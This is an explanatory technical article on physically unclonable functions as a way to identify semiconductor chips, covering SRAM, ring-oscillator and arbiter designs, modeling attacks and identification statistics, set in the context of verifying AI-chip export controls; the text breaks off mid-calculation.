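# Physically unclonable functions as a source of semiconductor chip identity

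## What a chip identity is and how silicon can supply one

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on the chip's random manufacturing variation. Chips of the same design give different outputs, even if they were neighbours on the same wafer, but each chip gives nearly the same output every time. Engineers use the output to recognise a chip or to produce a cryptographic key that nobody had to write into the chip. The usual alternative is a stored key, a secret that the maker writes permanently into the chip, mostly in fuses that can change state only once.

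Chip identity has recently become relevant to export control. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models, to China and some other countries. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though any such estimate extrapolates from known smuggling schemes.

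An inspector, or a server in another country, has to establish which chip is answering in order to check whether a particular chip has stayed where its export licence allows. The owner has constant physical access to the chip and controls the building, the power supply and the network. An owner who has sold the chip also has a reason to install a decoy that answers identity checks in its place. Bank cards face a milder threat, because the cardholder wants the bank to recognise the card and the typical attacker is a stranger who had it for a minute.

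### Labels, traits and secrets

The cheapest identity is a label, such as a serial number on a sticker, but anyone who can read a label can copy it. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes an alleged scheme that misused such labels. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, many of which went on to China, and the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. According to the indictment, two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes before a visit by the US Department of Commerce. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the two, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The most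 senior defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

Moving the number from a sticker into the chip's memory gives only limited protection, because the number is the same at every reading. An adversary can query the genuine item and replay the answer later. *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items*, an overview of PUF circuits in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that a server receiving the same number from a genuine item and a copy cannot tell them apart, and can at best mark both as suspect. Banks had this problem with magnetic-stripe cards, and had to replace the customer's genuine card whenever a clone appeared.

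A physical trait is harder to copy than a label. An inspector who measures an object in person with trusted equipment can recognise it by its surface texture or the exact speed of one of its circuits. Over a network, the inspector receives only numbers that the owner says are measurements. If the owner has recorded those numbers once, a decoy can resend them, so the trait identifies the object no better than a label would.

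A remote check needs a secret that the chip can prove it holds without revealing it. In the simplest arrangement, the verifier and the chip share a key. The verifier sends a random number, the chip combines it with the key in a cryptographic function and returns the result, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the two results. Because the random number changes each time, an attacker cannot reuse a recorded response. The verifier uses the serial number only to look up the chip's key.

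Public-key cryptography lets a verifier check a device's identity without knowing its secret. The device generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that anyone may have. It uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-chosen private key from public keys and signatures. A certificate is a statement, signed by the maker, that a given public key belongs to a given chip. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, the chip signs the number, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key and the public key against the certificate. The private key used for this is the chip's device identity key. An attestation is a statement about the chip's identity and firmware, signed by the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification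 Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that inspectors screen chips by serial number first, then confirm the serial numbers by attestation from a powered-on chip.

This holds only while the private key stays in one chip. If someone extracts the key, other chips can pose as the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security problem with using a chip to verify its own location. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but according to the same source, it is unclear how well the key is secured.

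Even if a chip's key is perfectly guarded, a signature shows only which chip signed, not where it was. A decoy at the declared site could forward each random number to the real chip abroad and return the real signature. Ping-based location verification addresses this by timing the authenticated reply, which puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from a trusted server. The reply must be authenticated with the key because any nearby computer can reply quickly.

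In this setting, a PUF is an alternative to fuses as the source of the secret, and the signatures and certificates stay the same. In *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) originally argued for another source because an embedded key is only as secure as the package protecting it, and a package that strongly resists attack is expensive and difficult to build.

### Why two chips of one design differ

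A foundry prints every chip of a design from the same masks, but the transistors still come out slightly different. One cause is variation in the dopants, atoms such as boron or phosphorus added to silicon to give it its electrical properties. The foundry controls the average dose it fires into the wafer, but not where each atom comes to rest or exactly how many land in one transistor. If the average count is *N*, the actual count varies by chance by about √*N*. That is 1 per cent for a large transistor with 10,000 dopant atoms and 10 per cent for a small one with 100. Differences in the number and positions of the atoms shift the transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, and therefore its speed.

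Transistors also differ because the light and chemicals that define their gates leave rough edges. These edges vary by a nanometre or so, which matters when the gate is only tens of nanometres long. The fin-shaped transistors in current AI chips have very little dopant in the channel, so rough edges and the random grain of the metal gate account for more of the difference between them.

Gassend and colleagues put the random part of the variation in circuit delay at 5 per cent or more. They noted that relative variation tends to grow as devices shrink, as expected from the √*N* rule. Not all variation helps identify a chip, however. A flaw in a mask recurs on every chip made from that mask, so it cannot distinguish between them. Temperature and supply voltage shift all the transistors on a chip together. PUF designers therefore compare parts that have the same design and are close together,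 so that most of the common influences cancel and the accidental difference remains.

A chip's maker cannot choose the tiny variations that distinguish it from other chips of the same design, because they are smaller than the tolerance of the maker's equipment. These variations remain even though foundries constantly work to reduce them, since variation limits how densely they can pack circuits. To duplicate a given chip, someone would have to produce a huge number of chips, measure each one precisely and hope for a match. Gassend and colleagues call a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if making two identical ones is technically impossible with feasible resources, and they argue that such a PUF greatly reduces how much one must trust its maker.

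Even a maker that cannot build a duplicate chip can measure a chip before shipping it and keep a copy of the results. It could also install an ordinary algorithm that imitates a PUF and whose outputs it knows in advance. This is less of a worry for export control than it might be elsewhere, because the verifier relies on the maker's certificates anyway and the adversary is the chip's owner. A foreign buyer or a treaty partner may be more concerned.

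### Challenges, responses and enrolment

The idea started in optics. In September 2002 Ravikanth Pappu and three colleagues from MIT described a token made of tiny glass spheres in clear epoxy. Laser light shining through the token produces a speckle pattern, which a reading device turns into a key. Changing how the laser strikes the token gives a different key. According to MIT News' *New approach to secure digital information developed at MIT*, the positions of the spheres hold around a trillion bits of information, and a token costs pennies. Pappu's group called the token a physical one-way function, meaning one that is easy to evaluate but very hard to reverse.

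Two months later Gassend and colleagues, also at MIT, showed that ordinary integrated circuits could do something similar without a laser or special material. Earlier circuits had already used manufacturing variation to give each chip one fixed number. The new step was to measure delays along many paths through a circuit, so that one chip could respond to many different inputs. They tried this on field-programmable gate arrays, commercial chips that a user can rewire, and found that they could reliably tell individual chips apart despite considerable environmental changes. They called the device a "physical random function" but kept the abbreviation PUF, partly because it was easier to say and partly because "PRF" already meant a pseudo-random function.

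The vocabulary dates largely from that work. The input to a PUF is called a challenge, the bits it returns are called the response, and the two together are called a challenge-response pair. In some circuits the challenge is a string of bits that steers a signal along one path or another, and in others it is little more than switching on a block of memory. The response is a physical measurement, so a few of its bits may flip from one reading to the next.

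For that reason, every use of a PUF begins with enrolment, a trusted first measurement of the chip against which later responses are compared. Enrolment must happen before the chip reaches anyone with a motive to cheat. If the owner supplies the first measurement, it may come from the decoy.

PUFs fall into two classes, according to how many challenges they accept and who sees the responses.

A challenge-response PUF accepts a very large number of challenges and sends its responses to the verifier. At enrolment, the verifier records a secret sample of challenge-response pairs. Later it sends one of the recorded challenges, counts the bits that differ between the new response and the recorded one, and accepts the chip if the count is below a threshold. It then discards the pair, since an eavesdropper may have seen it. The chip needs no cryptographic circuitry, which suits cheap tags, but the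 verifier must keep a confidential table for every chip. In the original scheme, a chip that had used up its table had to go back to the authority for new measurements.

A key-generating PUF has one or few challenges, and its response stays inside the chip. An error-correcting circuit corrects any flipped bits, and the chip derives the same key from the result at every start. That key can be the device identity key or the seed for it. Enrolment then includes reading out the public key and certifying it, after which any verifier can check the chip without holding a secret about it. This helps considerably when chips pass through several distributors and countries. AI chips already identify themselves by signature, so this is also the kind of PUF that would require the least change to them.

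The literature calls key-generating PUFs "weak" and challenge-response PUFs "strong", but these terms do not rank their security. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues state in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013) that the terms imply no judgement of quality. The attacks in that paper break several "strong" designs and do not apply to most "weak" ones. "Weak" PUFs are vulnerable in other ways, for example to an attacker who reads the bits as they leave the circuit.

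### What "unclonable" covers

"Unclonable" refers to the physical structure. Nobody can make a second chip with the same atoms in the same places. Someone may still be able to copy the output, and a remote verifier receives only outputs, or signatures that depend on them.

A challenge-response PUF can be copied in software. Gassend and colleagues foresaw this and described a "virtual counterfeit", a timing model that computes the responses the real chip would give. They thought it would be very hard to build, because the model would need the delay of every wire and device to within 0.01 per cent. Rührmair and colleagues later built such models for several designs from recorded challenge-response pairs alone, and anyone can duplicate a program. A key-generating PUF is even simpler to copy, because anyone who obtains the key can use it equally well in a decoy. The claim that PUFs cannot be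 physically cloned also has exceptions, since Rührmair and colleagues mention reports of physical cloning for certain key-generating PUFs.

The formal definition in the 2002 paper requires a PUF to be easy to evaluate and hard to characterise. "Hard to characterise" means that an attacker who has feasible resources but "no longer has the device" learns almost nothing about the response to a random challenge. The owner of an exported AI chip, however, may have it for years, and can measure it, heat it, run it at the wrong voltage or open it before selling it on. A PUF can therefore satisfy the definition and still fail against such an owner.

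Whether a PUF can identify a chip depends on four measurable properties. Uniqueness means that responses from different chips differ enough that no two chips are confused, even across a production run of millions. Repeatability means that a chip gives nearly the same response in a hot rack after years of use as it gave at enrolment. Unpredictability means that an attacker who knows the design, and may have seen other chips or earlier responses, still cannot guess the response in question. Secrecy under physical access means that someone with the chip on a laboratory bench cannot read the response or the key derived from it. A stored key provides the first three with almost no extra effort if the maker draws it from a good random source and the fuses keep their values, so the case for a PUF in an export-controlled chip rests mainly on secrecy under physical access.

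## Three circuits that turn variation into bits

Researchers have proposed more than 40 kinds of PUF. The most popular ones in silicon use memory cells, ring oscillators or arbiters, all of which a foundry can make from the same transistors and wires as the rest of the chip. This also makes them hard to separate from the chip they identify. Herder, Yu and colleagues point out in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications* that someone could detach an optical token, like the glass-and-epoxy one from MIT, from one processor and connect it to another, which would then pass for the first. An owner who had sold an export-controlled chip could likewise attach its token to a decoy.

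Each of these circuits compares two identically designed parts and outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which is stronger or faster. The circuits differ mainly in how many comparisons one chip can make and how much one result reveals about the others.

### SRAM cells at power-up

Static random-access memory, or SRAM, is the fast memory that processors use for caches. A standard cell holds one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, which are gates whose output is the opposite of their input. In each inverter, one transistor can pull the output up to the supply voltage and the other can pull it down to ground. Each inverter's output is the other's input. If the left output is high, it keeps the right output low, which in turn keeps the left one high. The reverse is just as stable, so the cell can hold either a 1 or a 0 for as long as it has power. The two remaining transistors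 connect the cell to the wires that read and write it.

When the chip has been off for a while, both outputs are at ground. As the supply voltage rises, the low inputs turn on both pull-up transistors, and both outputs start to rise. If the transistors matched perfectly, the outputs would rise together and the cell would stay between its two states. In practice, one pull-up transistor has a slightly lower threshold voltage and conducts sooner, so its output gets a few millivolts ahead. That output is also the input of the other inverter, where it weakens the pull-up transistor and strengthens the pull-down transistor. This holds back the other output, which lets the leading output rise even faster. The feedback continues until one output is at the full supply voltage and the other is at ground.

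The mismatch between the transistors is permanent, so a cell with a large mismatch starts in the same state practically every time. Electrical noise also shifts the voltages by a different amount at each power-up, which can decide the outcome in a nearly balanced cell. Suppose the mismatch has a standard deviation of 30 millivolts across cells, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.4 millivolts across power-ups. A cell with a mismatch of 12 millivolts would start in its less usual state less than once in a million power-ups. A cell with a mismatch of 1 millivolt would do so about one time in three, and a perfectly balanced cell would start in either state half the time. Only about 6 per cent of cells would have a mismatch smaller than the standard deviation of the noise, and two readings of the whole memory would differ in about 3.6 per cent of their bits.

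These voltages are illustrative, but the resulting error rate is close to a measured one. In *Physical Unclonable Functions and Public-Key Crypto for FPGA IP Protection* (2007), Guajardo, Kumar and colleagues wanted to stop people from copying the designs that customers load into field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). They read four memory blocks in two FPGAs repeatedly over about two weeks. On average, 3.57 per cent of a block's bits differed between readings. Between 8,190-byte strings from different blocks, 49.97 per cent of the bits differed, almost exactly the ideal of one half. When they filled the memory with zeros or ones before restarting the FPGA, the start-up values still differed from the enrolled ones by no more than 4.5 per cent, so the pattern was not simply a remnant of the stored data. The error rate was higher at extreme temperatures.

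Guajardo and colleagues called this an intrinsic PUF, meaning one that is already in the device and needs no hardware changes. *FPGA Intrinsic PUFs and Their Use in IP Protection* (Guajardo, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) shows the floorplan of a Stratix II FPGA with 2,544,192 bits of memory. An 8,190-byte response would occupy only about 2.6 per cent of that memory. Each cell produces a bit directly, whereas other PUFs need a circuit to convert a physical quantity, such as a delay, into a bit.

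Holcomb's 2007 thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Randomness in Integrated Circuits with Applications in Device Identification*, applied the same effect to radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. Many of these tags have no battery and power up whenever a reader's radio field reaches them, which gives a fresh SRAM reading each time. According to the lecture slides *Physical(ly) Unclonable Functions* (2011), Holcomb's group worked with off-the-shelf SRAM chips and with the memory inside a microcontroller. In *Power-Up SRAM State as an Identifying Fingerprint*, Holcomb, Burleson and Fu (2009) used the cells that start the same way each time to identify the chip and the noise in the unstable cells of the same memory to generate random numbers, without any dedicated circuitry.

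Herder and colleagues trace the idea to a 2002 patent, which predates both groups' work, and describe a custom array made in 2007 in which more than 90 per cent of the bits were stable. The work on ordinary memory added the insight that a chip might already have a PUF that its designer hadn't planned.

The chip has to read its memory cells before anything writes to them, so memory that the hardware clears at power-up will not work. Guajardo and colleagues chose FPGAs whose memory blocks do not reset. The chip can take only one reading per power-up. It must then erase the block or prevent other software from reading it, because the start-up values yield the key.

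### Ring oscillators

A ring oscillator is a loop of gates with an odd number of inverters. A signal that travels round the loop once comes back inverted, so the output keeps switching between 0 and 1. A full cycle takes two trips, so with *n* inverters and an average delay of *t* per inverter, the frequency is 1/(2*nt*). Five inverters with a delay of 40 picoseconds each would give 2,500 megahertz. If manufacturing variation made them 1 per cent slower on average, the frequency would fall by about 25 megahertz.

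Chip makers have long used such loops to generate clock signals and to check the speed of a batch of chips. Rührmair and colleagues note that the original silicon PUF paper proposed oscillating loops. Later work usually builds on the version in *Physical Unclonable Functions for Device Authentication and Secret Key Generation* (Suh and Devadas, 2007). That circuit has 1,024 oscillators, each made of five inverters and an AND gate that switches the loop on. Two selector circuits, called multiplexers, connect any two oscillators to a pair of counters. The counters run for the same time, and a comparator outputs one bit depending on which count is higher.

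*Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (Devadas, 2009) gives an example with oscillators at 2,467 and 2,453 megahertz. After one microsecond, their counters would read 2,467 and 2,453. After ten nanoseconds, both would read 24 or 25, and the circuit could not reliably identify the faster oscillator. The counters therefore have to run long enough for small frequency differences to show. Comparing the two oscillators cancels most of the effect of heat and supply voltage.

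*N* oscillators form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 oscillators allow 120 comparisons, but the results are not independent. If oscillator A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C, and comparing A with C adds no information. All 120 results follow from the order of the oscillators from fastest to slowest. Sixteen oscillators have 16! possible orders, or about 21 trillion, so an attacker trying to guess the 120-bit response would have about 2⁴⁴ candidates to consider instead of 2¹²⁰. If every order is equally likely, the response contains log₂(16!) ≈ 44 bits of information. For *N* oscillators, the limit is log₂(*N*!).

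When two pairs share an oscillator, the result of one comparison can help predict the other, even if it does not fully determine it. Suppose an attacker learns that A is faster than B. Of the six possible orders of A, B and C, three remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. A is faster than C in two of these, so the attacker can guess that comparison correctly two times out of three. To prevent this, Devadas suggests a conservative design that uses each oscillator in only one pair, which gives *N*/2 bits. By the log₂(*N*!) limit, 35 oscillators contain about 133 bits, just enough for a 128-bit key, while the conservative design needs 256 oscillators.

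The limit also explains why ring oscillators usually serve as key-generating PUFs. Someone able to choose the pairs and see the results could sort 1,024 oscillators by frequency in fewer than 10,000 comparisons, and then know the result for all 523,776 pairs.

Noise mainly affects pairs with similar frequencies. Oscillators slow down at slightly different rates as they heat up, so if two have similar frequencies at room temperature, the faster one may become the slower one in a hot chip. Suh and Devadas therefore chose pairs with a wide frequency gap. At enrolment, their method considers a group of eight candidate pairs, keeps the one with the widest gap and stores that pair's position in the group so that the chip can select it again later. The position takes three bits to store and is not secret, but Devadas warns that such selection data can leak information about the response if the candidate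 bits are not independent.

Devadas reports tests of this design on 15 Xilinx FPGAs, at temperatures from −20 to 120 °C and supply voltages up to 10 per cent above or below normal. Responses from different chips differed in 46.6 per cent of their bits on average, while responses from the same chip differed in at most 0.6 per cent. *Physical(ly) Unclonable Functions* gives similar figures of 46.15 and 0.48 per cent. Devadas puts maximum error rates at 15 to 20 per cent without the selection step, so most of the reliability comes from discarding close pairs.

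The selection step requires many oscillators. Devadas's measurements cover about 8,000 bits from only 1,024 oscillators because each oscillator appears in many pairs. That total is below the log₂(*N*!) limit of 8,769 bits for 1,024 oscillators, but the bits are unlikely to be independent. Using each oscillator in only one candidate pair and keeping one pair in eight would produce 64 bits. Under these conservative assumptions, a 128-bit key would need 2,048 oscillators.

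The oscillators must also have the same internal layout. If the wires in one loop were longer by design, that loop would be slower on every chip, and comparing it with other loops would give little information about the individual chip. The wiring outside the loops matters much less, because it does not affect their frequency. Devadas could therefore build the circuit on standard FPGAs without controlling where the design software placed the counters and multiplexers.

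Position on the chip can still introduce a bias. Transistors in one region may be faster than those in another, and if this pattern repeats from chip to chip, comparisons between the regions tend to give the same answer on every chip. Maiti and Schaumont, in *Improving the Quality of a Physical Unclonable Function Using Configurable Ring Oscillators*, note that this correlated variation restricts which oscillators a designer can usefully compare. Neighbouring oscillators are the safest choice. Such a bias may be why the measured distance between chips was about 46 per cent rather than 50.

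### Arbiters and the additive delay model

An arbiter PUF sends a signal along two paths and detects which copy arrives first. The paths run through a series of stages, typically 64 or 128, each made of two multiplexers and controlled by one bit of the challenge. Depending on that bit, the two signals either go straight through the stage or swap paths. At the end, a latch called the arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on the top path arrives first and 0 if the one on the bottom path does.

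Each challenge selects a different pair of paths, so a 64-stage circuit has 2⁶⁴ challenges. At a million challenges per second, reading all the responses would take more than 500,000 years. This large number of challenges is the main attraction of the arbiter design. A ring-oscillator PUF with 1,024 loops has only about half a million pairs and takes up more space. Herder and colleagues describe an RFID chip in which a 64-stage arbiter PUF and the circuit that supplied its challenges together occupied less than 0.02 square millimetres, even in an old manufacturing process with 180-nanometre features.

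One challenge gives only one bit, so to obtain a longer response the RFID chip expands it into a sequence of different challenges and runs them through the stages in turn. Herder and colleagues report that 256-bit responses from different chips differed in about 128 bits. Repeated responses from one chip differed in roughly 10 per cent of their bits. Errors are most likely when the signals arrive almost together, because the latch then has too little time to settle properly and its output becomes unpredictable. A balanced SRAM cell is unstable for the same reason.

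The number of challenges gives an exaggerated idea of how much there is to know about the circuit. To see why, let *D*ᵢ be the lead of the top signal over the bottom one after stage *i*, in picoseconds, with a negative value if the bottom signal is ahead. A stage that passes the signals straight through adds a small amount *s*ᵢ, because its top and bottom wires are not equally fast. A stage that crosses them reverses the lead, since the signals change places, and adds a different amount *t*ᵢ:

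*D*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ₋₁ + *s*ᵢ (straight)

*D*ᵢ = −*D*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ (crossed)

If *c*ᵢ is the challenge bit, coded as +1 for straight and −1 for crossed, one equation covers both cases:

*D*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ(*D*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)/2 and *b*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ)/2

Every later crossing reverses the lead that the signals have built up so far. The contribution of each stage to the final lead therefore depends on its own bit and all the bits after it. Let *x*ᵢ be the product of the challenge bits from stage *i* to the last stage *n*, and let *x*ₙ₊₁ = 1. Substituting the equation for each stage into the next one gives

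*D*ₙ = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ₊₁*x*ₙ₊₁

with *w*₁ = *a*₁, *w*ₙ₊₁ = *b*ₙ, and *w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ₋₁ for the weights in between. The response is *r* = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ), where +1 stands for the bit 1 and −1 for the bit 0. Rührmair and colleagues call this the additive linear delay model and describe it as the standard way to represent an arbiter PUF.

The table below follows a four-stage circuit through the challenge straight, crossed, straight, crossed. All times are in picoseconds.

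| Stage | Added if straight (*s*ᵢ) | Added if crossed (*t*ᵢ) | Setting | Lead of the top signal after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | straight | 0 + 3 = +3 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | crossed | −3 + 4 = +1 |
| 3 | +5 | +1 | straight | 1 + 5 = +6 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | crossed | −6 − 3 = −9 |

The bottom signal arrives 9 picoseconds earlier, so the response is 0. The formula gives the same result. The delays in the table correspond to the weights 2, −2, 3, 4 and −2. The challenge bits are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so *x*₄ = −1, *x*₃ = −1, *x*₂ = +1 and *x*₁ = +1, while *x*₅ is always 1. The sum is 2 − 2 − 3 − 4 − 2 = −9.

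The effect of changing one challenge bit depends strongly on its position. If stage 1 crosses the signals instead of passing them straight through, only *x*₁ changes sign, and the lead goes from −9 to −13. The response remains 0. If stage 4 changes from crossed to straight, *x*₁ to *x*₄ all change sign, the lead goes from −9 to +5, and the response becomes 1. In a circuit with 64 stages, changing the last bit nearly always reverses the response and changing the first bit rarely does, so responses to similar challenges are far from independent.

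For a 64-stage circuit, 65 weights determine the responses to all 2⁶⁴ challenges. Each challenge can be treated as a point in 65-dimensional space, where the weights define a flat surface with the 1 responses on one side and the 0 responses on the other. An attacker who locates this surface from recorded challenge-response pairs can predict the other responses.

Layout matters more for an arbiter than for the other two circuits, because the top and bottom paths must match through every stage. If the wiring made the top signal arrive 50 picoseconds early on every chip, and random variation changed that lead by only 10 picoseconds, nearly every chip would give the same response. This is a particular problem on FPGAs, where the user has limited control over the wiring. When Rührmair and colleagues built arbiter PUFs on Spartan-6 FPGAs, they had to add adjustable delays to balance the paths,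 because routing differences would otherwise have outweighed the manufacturing variation. On a custom chip, the designer can draw the two paths as mirror images.

### Attempts to break the linearity

Designers could hide the linear structure by passing the responses through a cryptographic function, but such a function turns one wrong input bit into a completely different output. The chip would first have to correct every error and would lose the simplicity that makes challenge-response PUFs attractive. Most proposals therefore add limited non-linearity to the circuit itself.

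The XOR arbiter PUF gives the same challenge to several arbiter chains and combines their output bits with the exclusive-or (XOR) operation, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, XOR is the same as multiplying them, except that the final sign may be reversed. With two chains, the response depends on the sign of (Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)(Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ), where *v*ᵢ are the weights of the second chain. Expanding this product gives terms such as *x*₁*x*₂, so no flat surface in the original space separates the 1 responses from the 0 responses. For four chains of 64 stages, the expanded formula has about 680,000 distinct terms. But the circuit has only 260 underlying weights, and an attacker can try to find those directly.

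Each added chain also makes the output less reliable, because an error in any one chain reverses the result unless a second error cancels it. If each chain is independently wrong 5 per cent of the time, the output is wrong 17 per cent of the time with four chains and 28 per cent with eight. Devadas thought in 2009 that designers could use up to eight chains with reasonable noise levels. A related design, the Lightweight Secure PUF, also transforms the challenge differently for each chain and combines the outputs into a response of several bits.

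In a feed-forward arbiter PUF, extra arbiters partway along the paths detect which signal is ahead, and their outputs control some of the later stages in place of challenge bits. Suppose that in the four-stage example an arbiter after stage 2 sets stage 4 to straight if the top signal is ahead and to crossed if it is behind. With stages 1 to 3 straight, the lead after stage 2 is +1, so stage 4 is straight and the final lead is +5. If stage 1 changes to crossed, the lead after stage 2 is −3, so stage 4 also changes to crossed and the final lead is −5. In the plain circuit, the same change would only have reduced the final lead from +5 to +1.

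The product of bits that multiplies each weight now depends on the delays as well as the challenge, and a tiny change in a delay can cause a sudden jump in the result. Rührmair and colleagues explain that this rules out attacks that rely on a smooth formula, except in special cases, although other methods remain. The extra arbiters also introduce errors. If the signals reach one of them at almost the same time, noise can change the setting of the later stage and with it the final response.

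The later interpose PUF combines both ideas. Its upper and lower layers are each an XOR arbiter PUF with one or more chains. The upper layer receives the challenge and produces one bit. The circuit inserts this bit into the middle of the same challenge, and the lower layer uses the lengthened challenge to produce the response. An attacker who records the response knows every challenge bit of the lower layer except the inserted one.

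The delay model shows why the bit is inserted in the middle. A challenge bit affects the products *x*ᵢ for its own stage and all earlier ones. At the start of the lower layer, the bit would change only one product and would rarely affect the response. At the end, it would change nearly all of them and reverse the output of almost every chain, so the design would behave much like an ordinary XOR. In the middle, it changes about half of them, and the effect on the response depends on the rest of the challenge. An error in the upper layer therefore changes the response only about half the time, so the upper chains add less noise than they would in an XOR arbiter PUF with the same total number of chains.

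### The circuits compared

For an AI chip that already identifies itself by signature, producing a reliable key from a small circuit matters more than supporting many challenges. SRAM has an advantage because it is a standard part that chip makers know how to build, although a separate SRAM block used only for the PUF makes it easier to control who can read the start-up values.

| Circuit | Number of challenges | Added circuitry | Layout sensitivity | Usual role |
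|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | One for the whole block, or one per address range | None if the chip can spare memory that it does not clear at power-up; otherwise a small extra block | Low: the standard cell is already symmetrical | Key |
| Ring oscillator, *N* loops | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, containing at most log₂(*N*!) bits | Hundreds or thousands of loops, two multiplexers, two counters and a comparator | Moderate: the loops must be identical, and those compared should be close together | Key |
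| Arbiter, *n* stages | 2ⁿ | Two multiplexers per stage and a latch | High: both paths must match through every stage | Challenge-response |
| XOR, feed-forward and interpose arbiters | 2ⁿ for an *n*-bit challenge | Several chains, or extra arbiters and stages | High: the same requirement applies to every chain | Challenge-response |

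## How many chips a PUF can tell apart

A registry of exported AI chips could hold millions of entries, and a noisy PUF response has to match exactly one of them to identify a chip. How well it does so depends on how much responses differ between chips, how much one chip's readings vary, and how many of the response bits are independent.

### Distance, error, bias and entropy

Inter-chip distance is the share of bits in which two chips' responses to the same challenge differ. With *N* chips, researchers usually report the average over all *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Two strings of fair coin flips differ in half their positions on average, so the ideal is 50 per cent. The bit error rate is the share of bits that differ between a chip's enrolled response and its later response to the same challenge, and the ideal is zero.

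Bias is a tendency towards 1 or 0. It can be measured across the bits of one chip's response or at one bit position across many chips, and the two results can disagree. Suppose a faulty design makes every chip produce the same alternating response, 101010 and so on. Half the bits in each response are ones, so each chip looks unbiased. Only the comparison across chips, known as bit-aliasing, reveals the fault.

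Min-entropy expresses this second kind of bias as unpredictability. If a share *p* of chips gives a 1 at some position, an attacker's best single guess is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), and the min-entropy of that bit is

*H* = −log₂ max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

A balanced bit has a min-entropy of 1. A bit that is 1 on 60 per cent of chips has 0.74, and one that is 1 on 75 per cent has 0.42. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, gives the same formula and warns that adding these values over a whole response assumes the bits are independent.

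### What the average distance misses

If a bit is 1 on a fraction *p* of chips, two chips differ at that bit with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50 per cent for a balanced bit and 48 per cent for a bit that is 1 on 60 per cent of chips, so bias has only a weak effect on the average distance between chips. Correlation between bits has no effect, because the biases of the individual bits completely determine the average, as Wilde and Pehl (2020) point out in *On the Confidence in Bit-Alias Measurement of Physical Unclonable Functions*.

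As an extreme case, suppose a 256-bit response consists of 128 balanced bits, each followed by an exact copy. Half the response is redundant, but the average distance between two chips is still 50 per cent. The standard deviation of that distance rises from 3.1 to 4.4 per cent, so pairs with unusually similar responses become much more common. Wilde and Pehl therefore consider it essential to test the whole distribution of distances, especially its tails, or to test directly for correlation between positions.

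Real circuits have milder versions of this problem. *Statistic-Based Security Analysis of Ring Oscillator PUFs* (Wilde, Hiller and Pehl, 2019) analysed the frequencies of 512 ring oscillators on each of 193 FPGAs. About 99 per cent of the variation was in the overall speed of each chip, which cancels when two oscillators on the same chip are compared. The next largest components were steady gradients in speed across the chip. If a circuit compares distant oscillators, such a gradient pushes many bits towards the same value. Even with neighbouring pairs, the number of ones in a chip's response correlated at 0.5 with the gradient along the line of comparison.

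The choice of oscillator pairs may explain why two analyses disagree about an earlier set of 96 custom chips, which Katzenbeisser and colleagues (2012) describe in *PUFs: Myth, Fact or Busted?* According to Wilde and colleagues, one analysis compared distant oscillators and could compress the responses to 77 per cent of their length, a sign of considerable redundancy. The other compared neighbours and found much higher entropy. Wilde and colleagues also compared neighbours on the 193 FPGAs, and could compress those responses to no less than 98 per cent of their length.

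A chip's position on the wafer could also matter, because manufacturing steps rarely affect the centre and the edge identically. Wilde and colleagues checked for this using serial numbers and found that FPGAs with close numbers were not noticeably more alike than others. Serial numbers are only a rough guide to where a chip was made, but the result suggests that an attacker gains little by buying chips from the same batch as the target.

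Shared layout has a clearer effect. *PUF for the Commons* (Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch, 2023) reports that many SRAM cells tended to start up with the same value across chips, in a pattern that repeated in blocks of 32 bits.

### A registry of ten million chips

Suppose each chip has a 256-bit response, 8 per cent of the bits are wrong at each reading, and the verifier accepts a match if at most 64 bits (25 per cent) differ from the enrolled response. Assume for now that all bits and errors are independent and that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

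The right chip gives about 20 wrong bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The verifier rejects it if there are 65 or more:

*P*(reject) = Σ C(256, *k*) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 65 to 256

Here C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 256. The sum is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so false rejections would practically never happen. But if the error rate were 15 per cent, the verifier would reject the right chip about once in 100,000 checks.

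A different chip disagrees with the enrolled response in 128 bits on average. The verifier confuses the two chips if they happen to disagree in 64 or fewer:

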